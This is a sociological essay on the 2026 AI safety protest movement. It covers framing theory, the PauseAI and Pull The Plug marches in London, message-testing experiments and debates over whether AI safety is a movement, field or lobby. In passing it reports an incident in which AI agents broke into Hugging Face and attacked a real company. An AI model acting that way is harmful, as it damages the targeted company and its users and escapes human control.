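A sceptic could object that an advance in AI is not a grievance. A reactor that leaks has harmed somebody, or at least might have, whereas a program does no harm just by getting better at writing essays. Someone has to persuade people that the improvement is a threat, and on this view that persuasion explains the mobilization.

The history of AI supports much of this objection. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Huge audiences watched, above all in East Asia, but most people treated the match as a sporting drama or a scientific triumph. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the match China's "Sputnik moment", meaning that it convinced the country to build more AI.

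GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was a larger step towards today's systems, but most people either didn't notice it or saw only a clever text generator. OpenAI at first gave access only to selected developers, and the public was preoccupied with the pandemic. Yet by McAleese's count, the number of technical safety researchers began to grow quickly at about that time. If GPT-3 was part of the reason, it motivated people who already had a theory of what better language models would lead to.

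ChatGPT was not much more capable than models that developers could already use, but anybody could try it for free, and tens of millions of people soon did. This suggests that people react to the capabilities they encounter and understand, which may lag years behind what the best systems can do.

But the sceptic is wrong that accidents are different in kind. Koopmans and Duyvendak tested this with the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper from each of West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Radiation is invisible, so people in western Europe knew about the danger only from journalists and officials. In the first weeks nobody could say which countries the fallout would affect most. If grievances caused protest directly, neighbouring countries should have reacted similarly.

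Protest surged in West Germany, where people blockaded sites, sabotaged electricity pylons and held mass demonstrations. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. France had slightly more protests but no real increase in protesters, and the few Dutch rallies drew only dozens of people. Official responses varied just as much. At one bridge over the Rhine, lettuces on the German side stayed in the ground, while authorities on the French side declared theirs harmless.

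Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to conditions in each country before the disaster. West Germans were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The main opposition party was against the plant, and state governments could contradict the federal government's reassurances. The French movement had been marginal since 1981, and no major party supported it. The Dutch government faced an election and quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, so protesters had nothing to stop. Because West Germany had all the advantages, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

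The American reaction to Three Mile Island fits the same pattern. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that earlier nuclear accidents in the United States had killed people but drawn far less notice. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the 1979 accident, and the plant's owners issued reassurances they later had to withdraw. Support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%. The essay advises people in AI safety to find allies and prepare policies before a comparable "warning shot", an AI accident that does visible damage short of catastrophe.

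By July 2026 they had done a good deal of this, partly with donors' money. METR could investigate the break-in because the AI safety movement had spent years training people for such work. Hubinger had been a researcher at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. The movement had therefore helped supply some of the people who told the public what the accident meant, although Coxon worked on making models more capable. PauseAI had local groups and trained volunteers ready for the people who then signed up. It was close to running out of money at the time, so its income does not explain the surge.

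Interpretation also has limits. PauseAI was already well organised when Sharma's warning reached the public, but the warning moved few people. Even skilled activists could not have turned a game of Go into a reason to march on Downing Street. Koopmans and Duyvendak themselves allow that protest in West Germany might have grown less without Chernobyl.

Protests in the United States, where the companies are, offer a partial check on the London figures. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 activists rallied in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. It was a Tuesday, a bad day for a march, and the organisers had spread their supporters over the whole country. The group behind the rallies, Irreplaceable, had started in August, before Coxon resigned.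 Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, so the alarm in September reached a protest network that people from older movements had already begun to build.

Miller told Foot that PauseAI's growth had mimicked the curve of AI progress, but the history of nuclear power gives a reason to doubt that the two will keep rising together. In 1978 slightly more French people found nuclear power's risks unacceptable than found it worthwhile, and France had Europe's strongest anti-nuclear movement. The government built its reactors anyway, and by 1987 supporters outnumbered opponents. In Italy and Denmark, where the plans had failed, opponents' margin over supporters grew by 70 and 52 percentage points. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people tend to stop seeing something as a problem once they think they cannot change it. With two polls and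 eight countries, they can't rule out other explanations. But if they are right, faster AI progress could shrink PauseAI as easily as enlarge it, depending on whether the people who signed up in September come to believe that anyone can slow that progress.

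## The London protest coalition of 2026 and the choice of message

What campaigners say is wrong with AI partly determines whether people think anyone can slow it down. PauseAI warns that AI may kill everyone. Pull The Plug, which marched with PauseAI in February 2026, talks mainly about Big Tech, copyright and data centres. Framing theorists would expect the choice of message to affect who joins, even if the danger and the advertising budget stayed the same.

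### Three tasks and four kinds of alignment

The sociologist David Snow and three colleagues introduced frame alignment in a 1986 paper, drawing on fieldwork with peace campaigners, neighbourhood groups and two religious movements. They thought earlier researchers had asked whether people had grievances but neglected how people interpreted them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses "frame" to mean a schema through which people make sense of the world and act. Snow and his colleagues argued that people join a movement only once their own frame fits the movement's, and that activists do much of the work of aligning the two.

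Benford and Snow's 2000 review divides this work into three tasks. Activists have to say what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act themselves. The title of the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers most of this. Building superintelligent AI is the problem, not building it is the remedy, and the reader's own life is the reason to act. But the title doesn't suggest anything practical an ordinary reader could do. People need to believe both that a danger is serious and that they can affect it, and the worse the danger sounds, the harder it is to believe they can affect it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

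Snow and his colleagues described four ways of bringing a recruit's frame and a movement's frame together.

| Kind of alignment | What activists do | An AI safety example |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridging** | Link the cause to people with a compatible concern who have had no contact with it | The 2023 extinction statement, which set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war |
| **Amplification** | Strengthen a value or belief that people already hold | PauseAI's charge that Google DeepMind broke its promises, which can anger people with no opinion on superintelligence |
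| **Extension** | Add issues that matter to possible recruits but were not central to the cause | The March 2023 pause letter, which warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control |
| **Transformation** | Replace the way people understand something | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which asks readers who see AI as a tool to see it as something its makers grow and cannot control |

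Bridging and extension are easy to confuse, but groups that bridge keep their own concerns and cooperate where these overlap, while a group that extends its frame takes on new concerns, and its older members may object. Transformation requires more of recruits than either. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and found that one of the main disputes about the technology was whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a mind.

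### "Slow down" in King's Cross

Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull The Plug at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the march they organised with PauseAI in February 2026, past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

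PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, compared AI with nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children. One of a group of picture-book authors and illustrators had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence worried about being turned into paperclips, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal too well.

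Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's international organisation, told the marchers, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. This is bridging, since PauseAI did not take up copyright as its own cause and nobody asked the illustrators to believe that AI could cause extinction. Lurken likewise thought that present harms and future catastrophes need not "be played out against each other".

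Experimental evidence supports her view. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms, as many AI ethics researchers had feared. Such talk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

The marchers agreed less about the remedy than Fournes suggested. A citizens' assembly might hear all the evidence and vote to continue AI development. Some illustrators would presumably be satisfied with payment for their work. A musician at the march suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI, which would do little about a dangerous system still in training. "Slow down" united these people because no government was offering any of them a deal. PauseAI might lose the illustrators' support if Parliament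 passed a good copyright law.

### Pull The Plug's march on Downing Street

The march of 5 December had a different message. Pull The Plug's sign-up form let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but anyone coming because of extinction risk had to tick "Other".

Royle (2026) covered the march in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* for Socialist Worker, a newspaper that is itself campaigning against Big Tech. Thirty-five people had come by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks plans a large data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about its water use after a severe drought. Another speaker opposed a data centre on an old brewery site in Brick Lane, east London, because it would take land in a borough that badly needs housing. A student spoke about graduating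 into a stagnant economy. One of the organisers called AI "extractive capitalism at its worst".

This is mainly amplification, because many people already thought that big companies and governments make decisions without consulting them, and Pull The Plug gave them a new and very large example. It did not need to change anyone's idea of what AI is. For Extinction Rebellion, which Mills names as a co-organiser and Royle doesn't mention, joining was an extension of its climate campaign. Mills also reports placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", so the fear of losing control had not disappeared.

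There was limited bridging. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations" with concerns about AI, and some of them rewrote the invitation for their own members. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) repeats most of Pull The Plug's opening list of harms and adds "psycho-spiritual" impacts. The group also told its members that people of faith had something to contribute, and pointed them to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

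Neither Mills nor Royle lists PauseAI among the organisers of the December march. By Mills's figures, PauseAI's own march two weeks earlier drew more people. The difference may mean little, because counts of PauseAI's march vary, and PauseAI had just seen a surge of sign-ups while Pull The Plug was barely a year old. But if a longer list of grievances were enough to draw a bigger crowd, the December march should have been clearly larger.

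### Common ground with opponents of data centres

Opponents of data centres are the obvious allies in the United States. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting proposed sites. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to stop a project. That was six times the number of people who marched with PauseAI and Pull The Plug at the peak of their protest that February.

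Overtures have come from both sides. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly so that democracy could catch up with AI. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the American firm Engagious, describes tests of a policy package that combines stronger citizen control over data centres with an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and tighter export controls on chips. Adding data centres to a list of safety policies is frame extension, because AI safety campaigners had no particular view on rural water supplies until others raised the issue.

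The two groups support the same remedy for different problems. Companies need data centres to train more powerful models, so someone who wants to slow AI and someone who wants to protect a well can both vote against the same building. But if the company builds it two counties away, the well is safe and the model still gets trained. A pause on training could also leave many data centres running, since companies need them to serve existing customers. The alliance would slow AI only if most places refused data centres, or if local campaigners came to want national limits.

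It also takes some tact. People in AI safety tend to correct exaggerated claims about AI's water and power use, which is honest but a poor way to greet a new ally. Keeping quiet is risky too, because a group that campaigns on water while privately thinking it a side issue will look cynical if anyone finds out.

### What the message experiments found

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, so they share AI safety's aims and had no obvious reason to want its main argument to fail. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen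 messages each time.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk more often came out as least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest score. Trippenbach and colleagues' summary describes it as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

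That exception matters because people of that age are the most likely to have free time and no children, and movements recruit heavily among them. The method measures only how messages compare, so a message can come last because it doesn't interest people or because the other five themes are excellent. Also, nobody in the survey had to sign or join anything.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered trial it reported in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then compared how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are presumably relative to the most effective harm, not percentages of readers who were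 ready to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Extinction came last in both the American and British results. The best message seems to differ between the two, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental one. Some readers may distrust the result that environmental harm won, because Social Change Lab's founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and the Climate Emergency Fund is among the lab's donors, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The lab preregistered its analysis, which reduces this worry.

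An issue can also alarm people without moving them to act. Transformer reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But people who are frightened of drones may still think they can do nothing about them, whereas they can object to a planning application before a set deadline.

The way a catastrophe is described also matters. In the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the most compelling story was an invented one about a single identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports. It may be a mistake to treat "extinction" as a single message that either works or doesn't, because a story about one victim can lead people towards the same conclusion as a statement about everyone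 dying.

Both large experiments came before the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues had offered three reasons why extinction fails to move people, all of which they acknowledge inferring from research on other subjects: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The events of 2026 should have weakened the third reason, since AI agents had by then attacked a real company, but not the first.

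Engagious's research in August 2026 is the closest thing to a later test, though it also came before the September alarms. In its first round, people supported six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. The researchers had tried to worry them by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which matches YouGov's later finding that fear of extinction had risen only among liberals. Benford and Snow would attribute such a difference partly to the speakers' credibility, which is one of their conditions for a frame to resonate.

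Nobody seems to have repeated either large experiment since September, so the best evidence about what happened next is PauseAI's surge in sign-ups. Joseph Miller told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked, which suggests that people can be recruited with warnings about extinction after all. Miller had a motive to believe this, but tens of thousands of people did sign up.

This need not contradict the experiments, because they measured the average person's response, and a movement can grow without persuading the average person. If the extinction message strongly moved only 1% of Britain's roughly 55 million adults, PauseAI would have more than half a million possible recruits. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one such recruit, Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics studies at Leicester on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years.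 She cries about it a few times a week, and she helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. A message about electricity bills might have scored better with her neighbours, but it seems unlikely to make anyone leave university.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety should not try to build a mass movement under any slogan. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he wrote that most public support for regulating AI does not come from arguments about loss of control. Organisers would therefore have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and Big Tech. He expects these issues to take over, because they are more politically attractive and safety advocates would struggle to keep everyone to their own message.

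Leicht also argues that a movement's members commit to specific demands and feel betrayed when leaders change them, while AI safety policy has to change often because the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would by now be campaigning about an obsolete model. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Politicians could also satisfy a vaguely angry public with rules that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

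Leicht also fears for AI safety's credibility. He argues that the 99 senators who voted to protect state AI laws in 2025 believed the public opposition was real. If safety donors start paying to create public opposition, industry lobbyists can dismiss all of it as artificial, including the part that would have existed anyway. The protesters' mistakes would also hurt researchers and policy groups. Leicht accepts that radicals can sometimes help moderates, but only if people can tell them apart, which is difficult when both depend on the same funders. He would prefer groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists, workers or the young.

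PauseAI answers the general case by saying that good arguments have not been enough. Saskia Bricmont of the European Parliament, for example, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Fournes also treats the mix of causes at the February march as an advantage, telling the crowd that when so many different people say the same thing, "maybe it's time to listen".

Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a campaign narrowly about AI safety is likely to fail, but they think public pressure is necessary and want a broader movement that starts from jobs, children and relationships. They argue that lawmakers angry about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot might require testing before release and outside audits, and impose legal liability. A government could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They concede that lawmakers might stop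 at parental controls. Organisers in Pittsburgh are trying something similar on a small scale. Their AI safety coalition includes two unions and a student Democratic group, and it wants a treaty between the United States and China.

Social Change Lab made another version of this argument in Waging Nonviolence (2025). It said that protests over AI had remained scattered, each about its own harm, while climate campaigners had joined fragmented concerns into one global demand. The comparison is encouraging about recruitment but less encouraging about results, since emissions are still far above what those campaigners wanted.

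The events of 2026 support Leicht on dilution more than on credibility. Extinction was among the concerns raised in February, but the December invitation did not mention it. Nobody captured PauseAI, which kept its demand and marched separately, while Pull The Plug was a new organisation with its own aims from the start. The December march, with its separate blocs for students and trade unionists, looked quite like the collection of constituency groups that Leicht recommends.

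Leicht's objection about changing demands applies better to detailed rules than to a pause. PauseAI still wants the most advanced AI development to stop, and that demand makes as much sense for the models of 2026 as it did for GPT-4. Leicht contrasts AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which had one large and simple goal. A treaty to halt advanced AI is a goal at least as large and about as simple.

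PauseAI has spent so little that the industry would have trouble discrediting it as a front for donors. The attack on Sam Altman's home did produce guilt by association, and the leader of PauseAI US had to answer for it in Washington. Officials still adopted several ideas from safety researchers later that year, but probably more because of the incidents at AI companies than because of any protest. The movement may therefore have done some damage that these more important events concealed.

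### Reach, resonance and money

Framing theory poses a problem for both sides of the ideas-versus-money dispute. People who credit ideas usually mean that the arguments were good. But if the same argument recruits thousands when a researcher who has just resigned makes it and almost nobody when a philosopher does, its quality cannot explain the difference. People who credit money face a similar problem, because Drew Spartz turned a failed video into one with 10 million views by changing a word in its title, which required no donor money.

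An organisation can buy reach, as ControlAI did when its paid collaboration with a YouTube creator put its case before far more people than its own channel had. Whether reach is enough depends on the kind of frame alignment. Snow and his colleagues thought of bridging largely as a matter of contact, since the recruits already agree but nobody has approached them. An organisation can pay for contact through mailing lists, advertisements and staff who phone churches and unions. Transformation is much harder to buy, because seeing an advertisement ten times doesn't persuade someone who thinks of AI as a tool and finds the idea that it is a threat silly.

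Money can also pay for research into which messages resonate. Social Change Lab proposed a total budget of $52,750, including $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its experiments. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend nearly twice that total each month on video creators. A donor could learn a good deal about whether those videos persuade anyone by spending as much on research as the institute planned to spend on creators in two weeks. Such research helps campaigners choose between messages, but it doesn't make an unwelcome message popular. Both large experiments were also poor guides to September 2026 because the news had changed.

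Many Americans feared extinction long before September 2026, but very few had joined anything. If they only needed someone to contact them, more money for PauseAI would have started the surge much earlier. If they needed a sense of urgency, most of that money would have been wasted until something made the threat feel urgent. Coxon's post doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was more startling than earlier warnings and also reached far more people. Campaigners could test the explanations by paying to show his warning and Mrinank Sharma's quieter one to random groups of equal size and counting how many people in each group join. Similar numbers would suggest that PauseAI had mostly lacked an audience.

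## Movement, scientific field or elite lobby

PauseAI organises marches, Redwood Research publishes papers, Public First spends money on elections, and Anthropic's safety researchers work for a company that is building some of the most advanced AI. In ordinary speech, they all belong to AI safety. Whether to call AI safety a social movement, a scientific field or an elite lobby is partly a question of wording, but the labels carry judgements. Tilly (2004) notes in *Social Movements, 1768-2004* that people now tend to call any popular action they approve of a social movement. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, Social Change Lab argued that there was no movement on AI yet, though it wanted one. By contrast, Eastman (2026) put "protests" in quotation marks in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*.

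### Two tests for a movement

*The concept of social movement* (Diani, 1992) compared the definitions of leading scholars and found that they largely agreed. A social movement is an informal network of people and groups who share a collective identity and are engaged in a political or cultural conflict. A single organisation can't be a movement, though it can belong to one. A coalition isn't a movement either, because its members cooperate for a purpose without coming to see themselves as one group. But Diani allows lobby groups with paid staff to belong to a movement, and doesn't require a movement to protest.

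Tilly's stricter definition requires a movement to make sustained public demands on some authority, use methods such as marches, meetings and petitions, and display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). Clergy or mothers with children at the front of a march show worthiness, and a crowd that turns out in bad weather shows commitment. Three online experiments in *How Tilly's WUNC Works* broadly supported the idea that bystanders' impressions of these qualities help explain their willingness to join. Tilly lists matching badges and costumes among the usual displays of unity, so the T-shirts that Eastman's headline treats as a sign of manufactured protests could also come from a sincere movement.

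The two tests give different results for researchers. LessWrong in 2010 would pass Diani's, since its members were in informal contact, had a strong sense of "we" and disagreed with most AI researchers. It would fail Tilly's because they made no public demands on anyone. Tilly thinks it a mistake to equate a movement with the networks behind it, as Diani nearly does. Diani's test is better for telling who belongs together, and Tilly's for telling whether ordinary people are taking part in politics.

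Diani holds that a collective identity also requires outsiders to see the members as one group. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is therefore some evidence that AI safety has such an identity. Writing from inside AI safety, da Rui and Fournes describe a division of labour borrowed from the activist Bill Moyer, in which policy organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI are "reformers" and PauseAI is a "change agent" that organises the public. They were asking AI safety donors for money, so they had a reason to stress the connection between these groups. Anton Leicht wants to keep protesters away from researchers, which suggests that not everyone feels this connection.

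### Frickel and Gross's four propositions

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, adapted social movement theory to explain how new ideas gain acceptance in science and scholarship. They focused on groups that pursue a research programme despite resistance from their colleagues. AI safety met such resistance. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had thought alignment, the work of making AI act in accordance with human values, "very fringe". Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

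People in AI safety knew about the theory early. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel for its website in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Frickel said that ideas succeed when their champions organise support for them, and that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" to explain intellectual change. He also warned that the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing a field. Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy.

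The first proposition is that an intellectual movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main tendencies of their time. This fits AI safety badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky had no academic post when he founded the organisation that became MIRI. Nick Bostrom was at Oxford, but as a philosopher he had little standing among people who built AI. Stuart Russell had high standing among them, but he founded his centre at Berkeley only in 2016, and Hinton and Bengio joined even later. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) describes another route that Frickel and Gross allow, in which newcomers enter a field and find that its accepted views don't match their experience, as women and Black scholars did in urban studies in the 1960s. Yudkowsky resembles these newcomers more, though he never really entered the field.

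The second proposition is that a movement is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, research money, prestige and rare equipment. AI safety fits this well, but its resources came from an unusual place. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, reports that Frickel and Gross thought a movement's members eventually needed secure academic posts. AI safety has grown a lot with few such posts. Companies own its rarest equipment, the most advanced models. According to Transformer, the average American computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

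The third proposition, that movements do better when they have more places to meet potential recruits, fits AI safety best. Frickel and Gross had laboratories, conferences and university departments in mind, and AI safety added student groups, forums and fellowships. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that the program's admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. The meeting places can't explain all of that rise, though, because AI was improving quickly over the same years.

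Finally, Frickel and Gross argue that success depends on framing ideas so that they resonate with people already in the field. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning researchers problems they could work on without believing that AI might cause human extinction. But it is hard to tell whether an idea spreads because it resonates or because it is funded. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author joked that academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, because there was free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed people to fund.

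Three of the four propositions therefore fit reasonably well. This is weaker support than it looks, because they are claims about what makes success more likely, which no single case can refute. Understanding Society describes them as generalisations rather than a general theory. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross attribute an idea's acceptance to social processes, not to its truth. This leaves a larger gap, because none of their propositions accounts for AI progress, which would probably have drawn people to AI safety even if the field had been badly organised.

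### How the field publishes and checks its work

A scientific field also needs ways to train people, shared methods and somewhere to publish results that others can check. AI safety's training programmes are well established. Its methods are fairly uniform, at least at conferences, where *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, though this agreement doesn't make the methods valid.

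Publishing is less orderly. Many researchers outside universities bypass conferences and post their work on preprint servers, LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that new members of the Alignment Forum have to earn the trust of existing ones, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. One reason for bypassing conferences is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest ones take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Krueger collected other reasons from researchers outside academia, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. This is efficient, but it also means that authors often have their results checked by friends.

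The founders of a new journal concede much of this in *An alignment journal features and policies*, writing that online feedback is very uneven and that often only the most popular work gets a close reading from experts. Company researchers have a different problem. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. These are anonymous recollections of one company, but they suggest that a safety team's published papers may be a poor sample of what it found.

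MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, proposed to pay reviewers, name them, and publish their guide to each paper's contribution and caveats. They hoped eventually to get from submission to publication in about a month. The Alignment Journal has since begun inviting papers and planned to accept submissions from anyone in October 2026. It is looking for work whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model", such as a theorem. It will reject benchmarks, as well as tests of dangerous capabilities that bring no theoretical advance, and is unlikely to review work on governance. Researchers will therefore have to seek review elsewhere for the evaluations that governments rely on most. The founders also had no plans to publish replications of experiments at first.

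The journal's money comes mainly from two AI safety funds. Among its advisers, Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which received the largest AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, and Jacob Tsimerman works on safety at OpenAI. Such ties are common in small fields, and the advisers have no say over individual papers. When a commenter asked whether the journal would accept support from AI companies, the reply was that this would bring too much risk of bias, but that the journal would consider donations from individual employees.

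Two 2026 proposals would set common standards for the research itself. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, starts from the premise that alignment researchers have to show what a system will *not* do, so they learn more from the 0.1% of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9%. One of Navaie's eight proposed principles requires researchers to publish their plans in advance and release their code and data unless doing so would be dangerous. Another requires at least one independent, hostile replication of every major safety claim.

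In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A more basic problem is that papers usually appear before anyone else can test their results, so the count might be close to zero in many healthy sciences. The pilot is evidence that alignment researchers don't get their claims checked before publication, but it doesn't measure how often others check them later.

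Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, focus on claims that a powerful model is safe enough to release. They argue that the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and outside bodies tested the model, but important parts of the risk report remained redacted. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure available.

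One proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ask for public evidence where that is safe and confidential review where it isn't. Authors who can offer neither could still describe their result, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. This seems a sensible compromise, because nobody would have to publish a test for bioweapons skills. But NeurIPS controls only the papers people send it, so a company that dislikes the rule can put the same claim on its own website, where most safety claims about new models appear anyway.

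### Four parts of AI safety

An elite lobby has insider access, gets its money from a few sources and has no members who can hold its leaders to account. A group should meet all three conditions to count as one, since a trade union may have excellent access, or a village charity a single donor, without being an elite lobby. According to Tilly, groups that already had money, connections and prestige have mostly won political rights by negotiating directly with governments, without needing a movement.

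| | Social movement | Scientific field | Elite lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company safety teams** | No. A team is part of one organisation, and its employer is building what the movement fears. | Partly. They publish and train researchers, but the company decides what outsiders can check. | Partly. Their companies have access and money, but lobbying is mostly other people's job. |
| **Independent research groups** | By Diani's test only. They share a network and an identity but rarely make public demands. | Yes, though a young one. They have training, common methods and a new journal, but little independent checking. | Partly. They have few donors and no members, but most do not exist to influence officials. |
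| **Policy organisations** | By Diani's test. They are in open conflict with industry but seldom bring out supporters. | No. They mainly use other people's research. | Mostly. They have a few large donors and no members in control, but their access comes and goes. |
| **Protest groups** | Yes, by both tests, although their numbers are small. | No. They do not aim to produce research. | No. They have little money or access and depend on volunteers, who can leave. |

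Individual employees can belong to a movement even if their company team does not. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned, which shows the kind of commitment Tilly describes. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development made a public demand. Their employers are much less open to outside pressure. According to *Whose Safety?*, AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the public, and most of these frameworks, with the exception of Nvidia's and Cohere's, contain nothing that would trigger action over racial discrimination.

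Policy organisations come closest to an elite lobby, though "lobby" fits them better than "elite". They lost most of their access to the White House in 2025, while the fellows whom donors had helped to place in Washington stayed on. An organisation that loses access to officials is still a lobby, but it is harder to describe as a group of insiders who run policy from behind the scenes, which is what critics often mean by "elite".

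Protest groups pass Tilly's test with some difficulty, because their numbers vary widely. About two dozen people attended a rally outside a software industry conference on 17 September 2026, at a time when PauseAI was gaining supporters by the thousand (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). It was a Thursday morning, but an established movement could usually draw more people. Commitment is easier to find, above all among the hunger strikers. PauseAI also stages its displays deliberately, since da Rui and Fournes cite Tilly and describe protests as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency". That doesn't disqualify PauseAI, because Tilly thought all movements put on such displays.

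Pull The Plug probably belongs to a different movement from PauseAI. Mills reports that its December march followed giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which suit a campaign against Big Tech better than one against extinction. When it marched with PauseAI in February, the two groups were a coalition in Diani's sense. They would have become one movement if the illustrators and the people afraid of extinction had come to think of each other as "us", but the groups' separate marches that winter suggest that few did. PauseAI and Stop AI seem to belong to the same movement, because both define themselves by the fear of extinction. They quarrel over tactics, but Diani allows for factions within a movement.

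### All three at different times

AI safety might be described as a movement, a scientific field and an elite lobby in turn. It began as an intellectual movement on internet forums, became a research field when donors funded it, turned to lobbying in 2023 and held large street protests in 2026.

The claim that an organisation has moved from research to advocacy is informative when it gives a date for the change, as with MIRI's turn to advocacy in 2024. Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific and intellectual movements may explain MIRI's early years, while political opportunity theory suits the later ones. The claim is also easy to test, because such an organisation should be hiring people who can write for the public or talk to legislators, and it should be publishing less technical research.

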